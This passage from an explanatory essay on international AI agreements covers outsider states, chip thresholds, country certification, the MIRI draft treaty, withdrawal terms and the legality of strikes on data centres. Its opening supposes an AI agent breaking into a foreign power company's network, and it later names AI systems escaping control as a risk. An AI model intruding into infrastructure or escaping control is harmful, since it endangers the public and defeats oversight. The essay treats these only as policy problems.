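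These gaps would matter most in a crisis. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that an AI agent found in the other's infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would have to explain within hours what the agent was doing and show that nobody had ordered the break-in. It would need the developer's logs and people who could read them, and at present it would have to hope that the developer offered both.

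## What can an AI agreement do about states that stay outside it?

Inspections and incident reports work only between governments that have agreed to them. Even if two members could check each other perfectly, they would know little about what went on in a state outside the agreement.

The most serious worry for members is that an outsider could build the kind of model they have promised not to build. To prevent this, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, who think AI much smarter than people could kill everyone, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates rest on a 2025 comparison of countries'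 best models and cover only the time others would need to reach the present frontier. Nobody knows how much more advanced a model would have to be to be truly dangerous.

Work can also move abroad, and people move more easily than data centres. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. They also cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. If a few dozen of those people took jobs in a country outside the agreement, they would take much of the necessary knowledge with them.

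An agreement can also cost its members' companies money. Chipmakers lose sales if members refuse to sell chips to outsiders, and AI companies that have to stop for safety tests may lose customers to outside companies that don't. Both industries would press their governments to relax the rules, and the pressure would grow as the outsiders did better.

### What an outsider could do with 10,000 chips

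Suppose an outside country gets hold of 10,000 AI chips, and each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the speed assumed earlier. Together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, they would need:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to the MIRI researchers. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost a little over $300 million, plus the building and electricity. Many governments and quite a few companies could afford this.

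Most of the world's AI chips are probably in the United States and China. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in their data and China about 15%. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and companies have built a great deal since. But if the split is still roughly right, an agreement between the two countries would cover about 90% of the capacity from the start. The other 10% would still be far more than 10,000 chips, since the largest single data centres have over 100,000.

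Members would also have to find the chips. The MIRI researchers think that data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The project in this example is therefore close to the smallest that members could expect to notice from outside.

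It would also get smaller, because developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability when algorithms improve. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. The table applies this estimate to the example and keeps the training time at 29 days.

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Chips needed | Could members find them from outside? |
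|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | Probably |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,100 | Unclear |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | About 120 | With difficulty |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP | About 14 | Hardly ever |

The trend may not last. If the compute needed halved only once a year, getting down to 16 chips would take just over nine years instead of six. But progress is uneven, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of improvements. Newer chips are also faster, so the number needed could fall more quickly than the table shows.

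An outsider can also start from an existing model. The MIRI researchers count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. No agreement can take those copies back. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so an outsider can probably download a model about a year or less behind the frontier. It could then train that model with another 10²³ FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips about seven hours and 16 chips six months.

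Refusing to sell chips might keep a state outside the agreement from the newest capabilities for a year or two. The delay would last longer only if members also stopped publishing the research and model weights that make chips matter less. Neither step would affect what outsiders already have.

### Certifying countries

Most proposals therefore combine refusal with some reason to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would get a certificate if its laws met minimum standards and its regulators could enforce them. The standards might require licences for training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train such models and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. These data centres would have to report customers who trained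 frontier models. A country too small to have its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

Members would enforce the standards through trade, by refusing to export chips to uncertified countries or import products made with AI from them. Governments usually prefer to leave this kind of enforcement to others because it costs them business. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of each member's own certificate, so that governments would find it harder to avoid.

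Civil aviation offers a model for dealing with states outside an AI agreement. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China and the EU have similar policies. No one has to force a country to comply, because its planes cannot land in the largest markets unless it meets the standards.

Officials can stop planes at airports, but AI services arrive over the internet or inside other products. The parties to the Montreal Protocol dropped a similar import ban on goods made using CFCs because customs officers could not recognise them. A car designed with an uncertified AI model would likewise look like any other car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and this difficulty makes their export controls more convincing than their import ban.

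Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force as a success, because many more countries now have satisfactory rules against money laundering. But most countries still don't apply those rules well. An AI certificate would need to depend on how well regulators enforce the rules, as Trager and colleagues propose, and someone would have to withhold it from important countries that had good laws but didn't enforce them.

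Certification would work fairly well on a country like D, which makes money by renting computers to foreigners and so needs chips and customers. To keep them, D would have to make its data centres report the secret training run. Certification would do much less about a government that trained a model for its own intelligence agencies and sold nothing. The proposal covers only civilian AI, on the expectation that military agreements would take longer.

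### Stopping the spread

In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argued instead that only one kind of multilateral arrangement has a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. In that arrangement, the leading states keep the technology from spreading and accept norms about how they use it themselves.

An AI agreement could follow the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and withhold the technology from states that stay outside it. Its founders would be the states that already had the most advanced AI. Others would join by giving up the option of building it and accepting inspections, and would get access to safe uses in return. The founders might accept this more readily than a limit on their own training because they would give up less, but that would also make other states harder to persuade. India rejected the Non-Proliferation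 Treaty as discriminatory, built its own nuclear weapons and eventually got an exemption from nuclear export restrictions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recognised that AI may also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A state that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while a state that steals a model's weights can run the model on ordinary AI chips the same day.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight, and a network of government safety institutes could order them to pause if the risk became unacceptable. This is more flexible than a ban, since a developer that passed its audits could continue. But the existing network of institutes does not include China, the second most important AI country. If the treaty relied on that network as it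 is, China would have no say in when developers had to stop and would probably stay out.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft goes furthest. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of its technical staff. Members would ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for R1. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members could improve existing models with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

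A country that joined would have 120 days to bring every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. It would also have to stop research that made powerful general models cheaper to train. The paper expresses dislike for this part but argues that a limit on chips alone would fail, for the reason shown in the table above.

In return for joining, members could keep buying chips and using existing AI models. Outsiders could normally buy neither AI chips nor the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes many ordinary chips for phones and cars. Almost any country would find this threat hard to ignore, but carrying it out would hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, unless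 members ended that too.

The draft encourages members to watch outsiders with satellites and intelligence services but doesn't oblige them to, on the view that fear of superintelligence would be reason enough.

Taiwan is an awkward case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China would never accept it as a party. Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits the treaty's inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's chip factories under the AI agreement with Taiwan's consent.

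If a state outside the draft agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

The paper accepts that no government is ready to sign the agreement it proposes. It suggests starting with transparency measures and adding the stricter limits later, which is roughly how arms control has developed.

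### Could middle powers start one?

Neither leading country has shown much interest in going first, so other countries might. Some of them have bargaining power because they supply advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of those chips, and two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan agreed to supply only countries that tested their frontier models, even the United States would have trouble replacing them quickly.

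The coalition's members would be taking a large risk. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on American protection, and American companies supply parts and software that the chip industry can't do without. Washington could retaliate before the coalition slowed anyone down, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. China would also have one more reason to build its own chip industry.

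A less confrontational start seems more plausible. Several middle powers could certify each other, much as Trager and colleagues describe, and agree on a test to require of any model sold in their markets. A country's entry would depend on its laws and the quality of its tests, and a member that left would lose only the others' recognition. The coalition could not inspect American or Chinese laboratories, and it would have little influence over models that developers kept for their own use. But Trager and colleagues think a small working group can make a wider agreement easier, because other states can see what will happen if they don't agree.

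### How an agreement might end

A government deciding whether to join will also want to know how it could leave. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. The members could wait for an expert council to declare development safe, but they might disagree with the council about which risks mattered. They could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. They could set a fixed date, which is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. A known date would also give companies time to prepare for a burst of training the day after.

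Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and serious damage to society. If the members could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

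That notice period is short because of outsiders. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that is well behind but then gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. With four months' notice, a member that reacted at once could start training again just as the outsider finished building. If no outsider could do this, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

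The three most detailed proposals compare as follows.

| | Trager and colleagues | The MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | A small group of willing states | The United States and China | NATO members and China |
| How others join | They pass an audit of their laws and regulators | They accept the limits and declare their chips | They sign, probably under pressure |
| What outsiders lose | Chips, and markets for products made with AI | AI chips, chipmaking machines and perhaps other chips | Nothing specific |
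| Monitoring of outsiders | Possibly a register of chips and their owners | Members' intelligence services | Finke assumes it may not work |
| Leaving | A state loses its certificate and its market access | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large groups of chips | Four months' notice |

### Would exclusion create a rival bloc?

Outsiders that can't buy chips from members have a reason to buy them from each other, and they might then write their own, looser rules. In Barrett's model, two rival agreements may not attract more members in total than one would. Trager and colleagues accept that a club can lose legitimacy with the countries it leaves out.

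How serious a problem outside states pose depends almost entirely on whether China and the United States both join the agreement. China is the only outsider with a domestic chip industry that could soon supply others, and it already has its own AI organisation in Shanghai. A coalition of the United States and its allies would therefore probably strengthen the rival bloc its members feared. The MIRI draft avoids this by making China a founder. Russia, India and others could still stay out, but they would have nobody to buy advanced chips from, at least for some years.

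Keeping membership open would also help, because an outsider is more likely to join if it knows exactly what it must do and can expect the same treatment as other members afterwards. Trager and colleagues suggest two levels, with basic standards for all countries and stricter ones among states that trust each other. That seems sensible for accidents, but if a model must never get out, countries at the basic level could still undo the work of the rest.

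### Enforcement without consent

Members can stop selling chips to an outsider without its consent. States have no general duty to trade, although particular trade agreements may limit what they can refuse. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs".

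The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, to justify strikes on states outside the agreement. Its argument is that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every country, and could appear so quickly that states might have to act before it exists. Many lawyers accept some right to act before an attack, but usually only when the attack is imminent and there is no other way to stop it. A training run is not an attack, and its developers may have no hostile intention. The members can't fix this by agreeing among themselves that such strikes are lawful, because the outsider has not consented and the Charter prevails over other treaties. If the strike amounted to aggression, the clause allowing it might be void, because most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, which treaties cannot override.

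The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that other states accept this as lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, with the United States voting in favour.

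The draft also sets a low bar for suspicion, because it counts any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country with 10,000 chips would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three days, and the resulting model might be no better than ones people can already download. The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

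The authors' best reply is that a government that believed a data centre was about to cause human extinction would attack it whatever the treaty's terms. Written rules might then restrain the attacker. Under the draft, it would have to announce its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the other state's government. Explicit rules also warn outsiders in advance. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but it depends on members being right about the danger and is of little use against an outsider with nuclear weapons.

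Members would do better to ask the Security Council first, since it can lawfully authorise force. If the United States and China had agreed on such a treaty, they could probably win over most of the Council's other members. Russia, France or Britain could still veto the use of force, but a coalition that couldn't persuade them would have a weak claim to be acting for everyone.

### Would the leaders just protect their lead?

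An agreement that keeps chips from other countries invites suspicion because the leading AI countries might want to do that anyway. The institutions in the MIRI draft add to this suspicion. The Executive Council can amend the treaty for all members if everyone on the Council agrees, so a country outside the Council could find its limits changed after it joins the treaty. Other members can make recommendations, but the Council can ignore them, and new members can join the Council only if the existing Council members agree.

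The limits would also affect countries unequally. American and Chinese companies could continue to sell models that they had trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty began, while companies in other countries could never legally train one to match. But the leaders would have to stop their own frontier training, which makes it less likely that the plan is meant to give them an advantage. The plan's stated costs include the loss of the American lead. A non-proliferation agreement that let the leaders continue training would deserve much more suspicion.

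As a partial answer, Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI institution reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI at the time, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for nuclear technology. A country that caught up would then gain a seat without asking the others for permission. The proposal also reserves places for countries without frontier developers, since accidents could affect them as well.

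Outsiders can judge the leaders' sincerity fairly easily by checking whether the rules apply to the leaders' own companies. The American rule on foreign data centres would fail this test, because it restricts Chinese customers but not American ones.

### When a serious outsider appears

Members might accept all this and still leave when an outsider started to catch up. The United States did something similar in 2002, when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which it and the Soviet Union had limited their defences against each other's missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". He was mostly talking about countries that had never been parties to it.

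A member of an AI agreement might have a legal argument for leaving even if the agreement has no withdrawal clause. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is one of the likelier changes to meet this test. The test may be harder to meet than Finke suggests, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee this problem.

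Finke and the MIRI researchers deal with the problem in opposite ways. Suppose an outsider takes four months to build a data centre with 10,000 chips and another month to train a model on them. Under Finke's rules, a member that gave notice on the first day could start training after four months and might finish at about the same time as the outsider. Under the MIRI draft, the member would have to wait a year, until seven months after the outsider had finished. It would also have to remove or disable its large groups of chips before leaving, and the remaining members could attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

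A short notice period for withdrawal makes it safer to join but easier to restart the race, perhaps because of a mistaken report about what an outsider was building. A long notice period makes sense only if members can stop the outsider by other means. If they can't, a government that feels threatened will probably ignore the notice period. The MIRI researchers admit that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it.

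Members could reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance on a joint response. For example, they could agree to meet within days if several of them had evidence of a large outside project, and to consider sanctions, an offer of membership or a temporary higher limit for all members. A member worried about an outsider could then ask for one of these responses instead of its own release. It would still have to show the others its evidence, which intelligence services dislike doing, and the others would have to believe it before the outsider's 29 days were up.
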